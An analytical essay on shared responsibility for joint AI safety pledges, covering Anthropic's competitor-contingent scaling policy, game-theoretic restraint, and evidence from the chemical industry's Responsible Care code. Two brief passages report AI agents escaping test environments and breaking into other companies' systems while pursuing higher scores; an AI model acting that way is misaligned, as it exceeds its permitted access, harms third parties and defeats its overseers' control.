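Believing that the others are complying can excuse a company that refuses. Suppose each refuser has seen a credible report from an industry body that the other nine companies are already installing the safeguard. Each refuser is then justifiably certain that its own refusal cannot contribute to a failure. If the report is wrong and all six refusers relied on it, none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void. The excuse requires certainty, because a company that saw even a small chance of failure could have reduced its chance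 of contributing by adopting the safeguard. Signatories of the White House commitments would struggle to use this excuse, because nobody was assigned to check what the others did.

Researchers disagree about how often responsibility voids occur. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) quotes Braham and van Hees's 2011 verdict that the conditions for voids are too restrictive for them to matter much. It also proves that voids cannot arise under a broad class of voting rules, in which an extra vote in favour never counts against a proposal, provided that members are free to vote either way. The ten-company pledge has the same structure if adopting the safeguard counts as a vote in favour. So if every company was free to adopt the safeguard and none had been misled about the others, someone is always responsible when the pledge fails.

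In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees are less reassuring about situations outside committees. They imagine two friends who agree to meet, forget to settle which of two equally likely places to use, and go to different ones. Neither place offered better odds of meeting, so neither friend is responsible for the failure. Two developers might agree to divide up their safety tests without settling who does what, and then both test whether their models help with cyberattacks while neither tests for help with biological weapons. But if the developers could have talked beforehand, both are to blame for not doing so.

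Even without voids, blame may be hard to divide. Braham and van Hees prove that unless one participant can force any outcome, a decision procedure will in some cases produce either a void or "fragmented" responsibility. Responsibility is fragmented when participants are responsible for different features of the outcome. If one developer's weak security lets a thief copy a dangerous model, and another ignored a warning about the same thief, each is responsible for its own part in what follows. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to a void, which would let culpable managers escape blame, but they acknowledge that fragmentation encourages arguments about who was more to blame.

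### Blaming the group itself

In March 1987, a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly 200 people drowned. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) recounts that the official inquiry found the ferry company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to receive a fitting penalty. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the case to argue that blaming individuals can leave some responsibility unassigned. He holds that a group can itself be responsible, a view he developed further with Christian List.

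Pettit also gives an example in which nobody seems to have done anything wrong. Three members of an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. They vote on three questions, and the cut goes ahead only if a majority says yes to each. Each member says no to a different question and yes to the other two, so every question passes by two votes to one. The firm therefore cuts pay, although each member's own answers imply that it should not. Pettit concludes that only the group is responsible, because each member can defend their votes.

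Braham and van Hees reply that each member could have voted no to all three questions, which would have been the best way to avoid the pay cut. Whether this was a reasonable alternative depends on whether members may vote against their honest opinion on a question to get the right overall result. If they may, all three are responsible, and no responsibility is left over for the group to bear.

Pettit also argues, on practical grounds, that if groups could never be responsible, people could arrange for a group to do harm that none of them had to answer for. Companies in a joint safety pledge could do this by promising a combined total without assigning any company a share.

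Not every set of companies can be responsible as a group. The philosopher Stephanie Collins compares three statements: that 19th-century industrialists affected global warming, that the fossil fuel lobby is to blame for it, and that BP has an obligation to clean up its oil spill. BP has managers who can make and carry out decisions, but the industrialists had no common decision-making body. Anyone who blames an AI company already accepts that an organised group can be at fault. It is harder to argue that sixteen companies named on a government's list can be at fault as a group. The Frontier Model Forum is a better candidate for blame because it is an organisation, but it can be responsible only for things within its power.

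Critics object that blaming a group lets its individual members escape blame. Thompson argued that collective responsibility distorts the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official caused and did voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a related controversy over whether blaming a group for harm that only a few members directly caused erodes individual responsibility and treats the other members unjustly. In the ten-company case, a headline that "the industry broke its word" harms the four adopters as much as the six refusers, which gives the adopters less reason to do their share next time.

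This is a good argument against blaming only the group. The ten companies may also have made a mistake together by setting a target of seven without deciding which seven or asking anyone to check. It makes sense to blame all ten for that, as long as the six refusers also answer for refusing.

### "We will" and "each of us will"

The ten companies could have avoided most of this argument by promising that "each of us will adopt the safeguard". Each company would then have had complete control over whether it kept its promise. Even the but-for test would identify all six refusers, because each would have kept its promise but for its own refusal.

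The pledge "We will make sure that at least seven of us adopt it" is vaguer than an individual pledge about who must adopt, but it may require more of the companies that do. A company that promised only to adopt it has kept its promise once it does so, whatever its rivals do. Under the joint pledge, a company that adopted it but said nothing while six others refused may not have done everything it promised, since it could have pressed them to join or warned the public that the target was out of reach.

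A pledge can combine both kinds of duty. For example, "each of us will adopt the safeguard by June unless seven others have already done so" keeps the target of seven but gives every company a default duty.

In the Seoul commitments, each signatory individually promised to publish a safety framework, so any signatory that missed the deadline broke its own promise. The fact that most of the others had kept theirs would not excuse it.

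### Developers and a shared testing contractor

Blame can also shift between a developer and the companies it works with. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an AI agent that escaped from its test environment and broke into an unaffiliated company's systems while trying to get a higher score. The testers had switched off its safety classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous behaviour, to measure its raw capability.

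Suppose several developers had hired the same contractor to run such tests, and the contractor had left a way out of the test environment. After an escape, a developer could blame the faulty environment, and the contractor could blame the developer for switching off the safeguards. If the escape required both mistakes, either party could have prevented it, so each is responsible even under the but-for test. Each party's mistake can affect the other's share of the blame, but it does not excuse the other. A developer might add that it trusted the contractor because rivals used the same one. That is a good excuse only if the developer had evidence that someone had checked the environment.

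Hilbert proposes dividing responsibility by how specifically each party intended the system's behavior and by what that party knew or should have known about the risk. He argues that people who give a system a goal bear more responsibility for that choice when the system pursues the goal in unexpected ways. He also accepts that each party's share is hard to prove when several companies contribute to one system.

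### Risks that companies do not acknowledge

Responsibility also concerns who should act before anything goes wrong. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared expert views on who is responsible for addressing AI risks with what companies acknowledge in public. They searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. In a companion study, 272 experts had rated how responsible different kinds of company were for addressing each risk, considering their obligations, abilities and contribution to it.

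The researchers found no apparent relationship between the two. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination by AI systems, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which a system acts against the goals or values of its designers or users.

This does not show that the other 11 developers ignore misalignment. A company can work on a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed. Saeri and colleagues say their results fit a pattern in which companies report risks to their own finances and neglect those whose harms fall on the public. That resembles free riding, but the study did not compare companies that had signed joint pledges with those that had not, so it can't show whether shared promises made companies less willing to accept responsibility.

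None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the risk that developers racing one another will release unsafe systems. Experts considered this one of the most severe risks, and no company could create it alone.

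## Pledges that depend on what competitors do

Anthropic no longer promises certain safeguards on its own, and the main reason it gives is fear of falling behind in a race. Its safety policy now contains competitor-contingent clauses, which make a company's duty depend on what its rivals do.

A pledge that depends on what competitors do makes an individual duty partly collective. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model able to help with biological weapons until it has installed a particular filter, unless a competitor releases a similar model without one. The developer still promises in its own name, but outsiders can't judge whether it kept the promise by its conduct alone. They also need to know what its competitors' models can do and which filters those models have. If every developer has the same exception, one careless release allows all the others to drop the filter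 without breaking their promises.

Some pledges that depend on competitors can only raise a company's standards, such as a promise to match any better filter that a rival introduces.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary, even if competitors did not.

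The promise had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces its history. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate. This exception, which was in a footnote, made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

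Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from "industry-wide recommendations" that it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic previously committed to security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights of more capable future models. That standard is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

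Some individual duties remain. Anthropic promises to keep or strengthen its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Williams and Freund explain that before the rewrite, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors have them or if it has a clear lead. As a result, uncertainty about how careful a competitor is, which used to leave the strict duty in place, now keeps it from taking effect.

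### The three clauses about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out the conditional duties in an appendix.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads with a "highly capable" model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
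| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard works significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

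A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress had doubled in speed, probably because AI was automating the research. A model that made biological weapons easier to build but met neither condition would not trigger either promise to delay.

Neither promise applies when several companies are close to the frontier and at least one is careless, as one would expect in a race. The clause about careful competitors requires evidence about all of them. If Anthropic had nine relevant competitors, and each independently had a 90% chance of being able to make the required argument, the chance that all nine could make it would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Anthropic would also need to know that all nine could make it, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the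 information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. In April 2026 it clarified on its page about the policy that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This may well affect what the company does, but outsiders can't accuse it of breaking a promise if it doesn't use that freedom.

The policy adds some accountability when Anthropic uses competitors to justify a decision. If the company considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because competitors' models pose similar dangers, its risk report must explain how that comparison affected the decision. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. This would leave a record of who made the decision and why.

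### A game between two firms

Two developers must each decide whether to hold back a powerful model while they test it. If both hold back, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, it gets −5 and its rival gets 6.

Without conditions, each firm does better by not restraining itself, whatever the other does. It gets 6 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 0 instead of −5 if its rival does not. Both therefore end up with 0, although both would prefer 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the same term to the real companies.

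In the next case, each firm chooses a lasting policy and can immediately see and respond to what its rival does. The table gives the first firm's payoff.

| First firm's policy | Rival always restrains | Rival restrains only if the first firm does | Rival never restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always restrain | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| Restrain only if the rival does | 3 | 3 or 0 | 0 |
| Never restrain | 6 | 0 | 0 |

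Joint restraint is stable if both firms follow the policy "I restrain only if you do." If one firm released its model, its rival would do the same, and the first firm's payoff would fall from 3 to 0. A firm that always restrains gives an incentive to release to its rival, whose payoff would rise to 6.

But two firms with this policy can also get stuck at 0, because if each waits for the other, neither condition is met. Neither firm then holds anything back, though both can truthfully say that they are following their policies. To reach 3, one firm must go first or both must agree on a starting date.

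The result also depends on how quickly firms discover a lapse. Suppose the firms play repeatedly and, as in the earlier example with ten companies, one discovered lapse ends restraint for good. If discovery takes one period, restraint again pays for a firm that values next period's profit at least half as much as this period's. If discovery takes four periods, a firm that lapses earns 6 in each of those periods, and restraint pays only if the firm values each period's profit at least 84% as much as the previous period's.

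Mistakes can end restraint between two firms even when neither cheats. If each firm has a 5% chance per period of wrongly concluding that its rival has lapsed, and all errors are independent, restraint has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving ten periods, because the firms must avoid an error in all 20 judgments. With a 1% error rate, the chance would be about 82%. With ten firms and a 5% error rate for each, it would be only 0.6% if one false alarm ended restraint for everyone.

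Firms could make restraint last longer by reacting only to two independent warnings in the same period. This would cut each firm's chance of a false alarm from 5% to 0.25% per period, giving two firms a 95% chance of going ten periods without one. But a firm that cheated might go unpunished for longer, which would make cheating more attractive.

Another weakness of Anthropic's clauses is that they require strong or clear evidence before a promise to delay takes effect. In the game, a firm holds back until it sees a lapse, or thinks it does. Under the clause about careful competitors, Anthropic has no duty to delay if that evidence is missing, even if every competitor is careful.

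### Whether four companies weakened their pledges

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, grades AI developers on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. In July 2026, the index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some cited conditions about competitors.

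Anthropic's texts support the finding. Version 3.0 dropped the general pledge in Version 2.2, and the list of changes up to Version 3.4 does not mention restoring it. But one of the institute's reviewers understated what remains by calling it mere "consideration" of a pause, since Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The exception in the footnote also made the old pledge less unilateral than the finding suggests.

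OpenAI's pledge is better described as weakened than voided. According to one reviewer, its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 leaves room to adjust requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. But the institute's own summary of the framework still lists a halt to development among the safeguards at the highest risk level, "Critical".

The reviewers judge Google DeepMind most harshly, saying it has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. The institute's summary of the current version, from April 2026, describes early-warning tests and a "safety case" (an argument that a system is safe enough) for models that cross a critical threshold. A safety case can lead a company to stop, but requiring one is a weaker commitment than promising to pause.

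Meta issued a new framework in April 2026, and the reviewers say it also retreated from its pause commitments. According to the institute's summary, one test for "Critical" risk is whether releasing a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario that Meta cannot mitigate. On an ordinary reading, a model does not uniquely enable a scenario that a rival's released model already enables. The threshold can therefore depend on what competitors have released, even though it does not mention them.

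Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to be cautious about the grades, which depend on judgment. It matters less for the finding about Anthropic, which readers can check by comparing the published versions.

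One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The dates only partly support this. OpenAI's framework came out ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so it cannot have been a response. Google DeepMind and Meta published their current versions about two months after the rewrite, but the timing alone doesn't show that they were following Anthropic.

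### The dispute over Anthropic's rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Version 3.0, defended it in a blog post that Williams and Freund discuss. His central argument, which also appears in the policy, is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This outcome corresponds to the −5 in the game. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

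Karnofsky also thought that sufficient regulation was unlikely and that the most demanding security standards were not currently achievable. Another argument for the rewrite is honesty, since a company that could be forced to pause if its model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

The old policy had such a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one. The timing is consistent with a defender's view that the change removed a temptation to underrate the company's own models, and also with the view of the institute's reviewers, who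 spoke of a "moving goalpost".

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options that Anthropic had. It could keep the pledge and pause, at the risk of falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the existing danger. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

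They also describe the drawbacks of losing the pledge. The pledge would have made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more embarrassing, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They add that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, and that it could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

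Critics of the rewrite reply that conditional duties make the race worse. One of the institute's reviewers said that all the developers tend to treat strict safeguards as optional whenever competitors do without them. The institute recommended that Anthropic restore its commitments to pause. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) instead questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

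The old exception supports both sides, because it shows that Anthropic had never promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but it also gave the company a way to respond to a reckless competitor without deleting the pledge. Williams and Freund worry that using the exception would have encouraged excuses about how little danger Anthropic was adding, but the new policy allows the same kind of argument. The new policy is an improvement in that it requires the company to make that argument in a published report.

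Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of rivals Anthropic has. If a rival will never hold back, an unconditional pledge loses Anthropic 5 in the game and achieves nothing. If the rival will hold back only when someone else does, the pledge is the surest way to reach the payoff of 3, because it settles who goes first. An opportunist, free to choose its policy after seeing the pledge, will take the payoff of 6. Karnofsky's defence is therefore strongest if the nearest competitors are reckless or opportunistic, and much weaker if they would hold back once another company did.

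### Support for a slowdown, with conditions

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has also said he would support a pause.

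The Future of Life Institute found that all three offers to pause came with heavy conditions. Several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to pause at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. No company had promised to move first. The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. This is the outcome of 0 in the middle of the table, where every firm is willing to pause but waits for the others.

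Amodei and others then signed a short public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder, it called for the ability to slow down if necessary, rather than a pause. It warned that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. Anthropic committed itself to the first, to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Only the second and third steps would coordinate a slowdown, and both depended on other parties.

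OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk expressed support but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they developed (*Outlook India's Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a model is a much weaker restraint, since its developer can still use it to build the next one.

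Governments were less receptive. The blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, while China's *Global Times* newspaper called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Any company whose support depended on both countries taking part was then under no pressure to act.

Competition law is another obstacle. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that US antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, even one the companies could verify. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reported that developers feared scrutiny from regulators even for working together on safety. A company can adopt a clause that depends on what its competitors do without signing an agreement with them, which may be part of the appeal, but it is unclear how regulators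 would treat matching clauses at several companies.

Some companies have nevertheless slowed down alone. Axios reported in July that, according to Altman, OpenAI had paused model training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on future ones (The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Amodei called the company's delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

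These steps show that a company has options between full restraint and none, which the two-firm game leaves out. A company that can hold back a little without serious harm to its business can go first and see whether others follow. The steps are much smaller than an open-ended pause, however, so they do not refute the claim that full restraint would be ruinous for a company acting alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wanted him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties joined, and saw no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it could not build AI safely. Agreement by rivals should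 change Amodei's mind if he objects to a pause only because others would not join, but it would not bring about a pause if he thinks one undesirable in any case.

### Which conditions outsiders can verify

Outsiders can partly check whether a company has a lead by testing and comparing released models. But Anthropic's clause depends on whether a competitor will "soon" have a highly capable model, and the competitor holds the best evidence of that. The duty also ends when Anthropic no longer *believes* it has a significant lead. Outsiders can't observe that belief, although they can examine the reasons Anthropic publishes.

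It is harder still to verify that every competitor can make a strong argument for the safety of its models. Outsiders can read what a rival has published but usually cannot confirm that its safeguards work as described. They may also disagree about what counts as a strong argument. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and says third parties should ideally decide. Until they do, Anthropic judges its own safeguards and the competitors on which its duty depends.

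The condition about better safeguards requires comparing costs, which companies rarely disclose. Outsiders cannot check the conditions for a joint pause at all until someone defines what would trigger it.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is easier to verify. It has a fixed length and doesn't depend on what competitors do, so an evaluator with access to the company's records could check whether Anthropic had kept to it.

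A company could write a pledge that depends on what competitors do by promising, for example, to keep a safeguard unless a named outside body confirmed that a competitor had released a comparable model without one. This would still protect the company against a reckless rival, but the safeguard would stay in place if the facts were uncertain, and outsiders would know whose finding could release the company from its promise.

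## The chemical industry's shared code before and after outside certification

It is too early to tell whether AI companies that sign joint promises later behave better or worse than those that don't. American chemical companies have had a shared safety code, Responsible Care, since 1989. For its first decade, it resembled the White House commitments. Members made the same promises, each decided how to keep them, and outsiders could not tell which companies had done so. But the law required chemical plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not their owners were members, so researchers could measure both groups in the same way.

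### After Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), quote a Dow Chemical executive who said the disaster taught companies that even the best safety record would not protect them from the effects of another company's accident.

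The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a code called Responsible Care. It made the code a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies, which produced most of the industry's output. The stated aim was to improve the public's opinion of members by improving their environmental and safety performance.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, customers' use of the products, and relations with neighbours, including emergency plans. They mostly prescribed actions rather than results. For example, members had to keep reducing waste and emissions, but the code did not specify by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or using less paper in its offices.

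Each year, every company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) that at first only the consultant who compiled the results for the whole membership knew how any individual company was doing. The association therefore assessed its members as a group, even though individual figures existed.

The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently violated the code, but it had not expelled any. Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. A trade association also depends on its members' fees, and a company that leaves still benefits from much of its lobbying. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In 1996 the board began giving one of its own committees the names of companies that had fallen behind, and board members and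 staff urged those companies to do more. Nash says some reportedly resigned under the pressure.

### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.

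They then calculated each plant's expected pollution from its size and line of business, and scored companies by how far their plants were above or below that level. Between 1990 and 1996, members' scores improved by 0.045 less per year than those of similar non-members, a modest gap given that the scores had a standard deviation of 0.8.

The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which compares each company with itself over time. In such a model, the estimated effect of membership depends only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore concluded that there was only weak evidence that members improved more slowly, but they were more confident that members had not improved faster.

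They also examined whether total emissions fell faster after the code began. The table shows the change in the yearly rate of reduction, in percentage points, calculated from their estimates.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, adjusted for their characteristics | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Companies, each compared with itself | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Plants, adjusted for their characteristics | +13.1 | +5.7 |
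| Plants, each compared with itself | +19.3 | +10.7 |

The difference between members and non-members is statistically significant in all four rows. Members hardly sped up at the company level, and at the plant level they sped up much less than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even if it was falling behind.

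### Whether dirtier companies joined or members slackened

Adverse selection and slackening can both leave a programme with poor performers, but they need different remedies. If dirty companies join to improve their image, an association can screen applicants. If members relax after joining, it needs to keep checking them.

King and Lenox found signs of adverse selection. In 1990, companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected for their size and line of business, or if they were in dirtier parts of the industry. Members also tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, which fits the idea that companies with the most to lose from a bad collective reputation have the most reason to join.

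But the association had imposed the code on its existing members, so the first participants may have been dirtier because heavily polluting companies had more use for a lobbying organisation, not because the code attracted them. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test of the code's appeal, because they knew that it came with membership. They too were dirtier than companies that stayed out, but so were the companies that left. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies into the programme or of clean ones out of it. Late joiners were much like early ones, except that well-known companies were no longer clearly more likely to join.

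Selection alone does not easily explain why members fell behind non-members after 1989. Before then, both groups had reduced their emissions at similar rates. Dirtier companies also generally improved faster than cleaner ones, so a group with many dirty companies would, if anything, have pulled ahead.

Slackening by members would explain the change, but greater pressure on non-members might also explain it. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. In that case, members did not necessarily reduce their efforts, but membership spared them the pressure that made others try harder. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were.

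### Correcting for who joined

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership on pollution from the effect of differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect how likely a company is to be a member but do not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied.

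For companies with several plants, the researchers used the characteristics of the other plants to predict membership. In their example, local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow can then meet the code's requirements more cheaply, which makes it more likely to be a member, but the cleanup does not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions change along with Dow's predicted membership, the programme is a plausible cause.

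This method does not work for companies with a single plant. For the full sample, the researchers instead used whether a company had belonged to the association before the code existed and how common membership was in its line of business.

The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with statistically similar plants of non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. Pollution intensity, which accounts for plant size, was 15.1% higher, so faster growth at members' plants does not alone explain the result.

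The estimate is less certain than its decimal place suggests. An earlier version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants, found no statistically significant average effect on pollution intensity, and the plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average. In the earlier version, the gap between members and non-members was several times larger before the correction for self-selection, which suggests that much of the uncorrected gap came from the kind of companies that joined.

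Both versions depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. A company that joined a lobbying association in the early 1980s may have differed from its competitors in ways that would have affected its later pollution even without Responsible Care. Statistical checks did not reject the instruments, but the researchers acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

They also looked for the pattern in Dawson and Segerson's model, in which some members cut pollution while others free ride. In the earlier version, they could attribute a statistically significant reduction in pollution intensity to the programme at only about 1% of participating plants. If some members were cutting pollution while the rest free rode, they were too few to bring down the average.

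### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

The same two researchers found a large benefit when they studied accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used data on 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 companies, again from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction, which implies a fall from about 4.3 to 1.3.

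A different method, which compares members' plants with non-members' plants of similar estimated likelihood of membership, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that would save $180 million a year. The researchers also estimated that accidents involving process safety or violations of the code fell by 5.75 per 100 plants, which is more than their estimate for all accidents. One type of accident can't fall by more than the total unless other types increase, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

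One likely reason for the different results is that accidents harm the company itself, while routine emissions mostly harm people outside it. An explosion can destroy a company's equipment and injure its workers. Barnett and King found that a company's share price fell by about 1.4% after an average accident at one of its plants, and by a further 2.6% if an employee died. Companies therefore already have good reason to use other members' advice on preventing explosions, whereas advice on reducing emissions may only show them how to spend money for their neighbours' benefit.

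Accidents are also easier to attribute to a particular company than emissions are. A newspaper can report that a company's plant exploded. Anyone could look up a plant's emissions, but few neighbours or journalists would attempt the kind of weighting and adjustment that King and Lenox did, which was needed to compare companies fairly.

The programme may also have changed some activities more than others. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized companies in which some managers said the code had changed little beyond their paperwork, while others called it a new way of thinking. But virtually all the companies had involved employees more in community relations, and all 16 had started to audit how carriers handled their chemicals. These changes could prevent or limit accidents without reducing a plant's routine emissions.

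Part of the difference may come from the statistics. The accident study based its instruments on the pressure companies faced from pollution regulators. If that pressure also led companies to replace old, accident-prone equipment, the study would overstate Responsible Care's effect. No one has directly tested which explanation is right, but the difference in who bears the cost seems the most convincing to me.

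A shared AI pledge may likewise do more to protect model weights, whose theft hurts the developer, than to limit AI-generated fakes, which mostly hurt others.

### Who gained from the better reputation

Barnett and King examined whether Responsible Care reduced the damage that one company's accident did to others. They tracked the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations over the five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of the programme the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible.

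The improvement came about because accidents at members' plants did less harm to the rest of the industry once the programme existed. Barnett and King think better communication was the reason. Members gave thousands of plant tours and talked to local officials, so an accident was less likely to make people suspect hidden dangers elsewhere. Members also helped one another respond quickly when something went wrong.

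But members' own share prices were no better protected than those of non-members. A chemical company could therefore stay out of the programme, avoid its costs and still benefit from the calmer reaction to members' accidents.

The industry's reputation with investors therefore recovered while, by the 2013 estimate, members' plants were polluting more than comparable plants. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by changing perceptions instead of dealing with the underlying problem. But if the accident study is right, some of the reassurance was justified.

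Other events around 1990 may also have calmed investors. Barnett and King checked whether the memory of Bhopal had faded and found no evidence that it had, but their models explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in share prices.

### From private reports to outside certification

The association gradually made individual companies more visible. From 1994, members could ask a consultant's team of industry managers and outsiders to review their management systems. About half had done so by July 2000. The team might confirm that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but it did not assess whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it.

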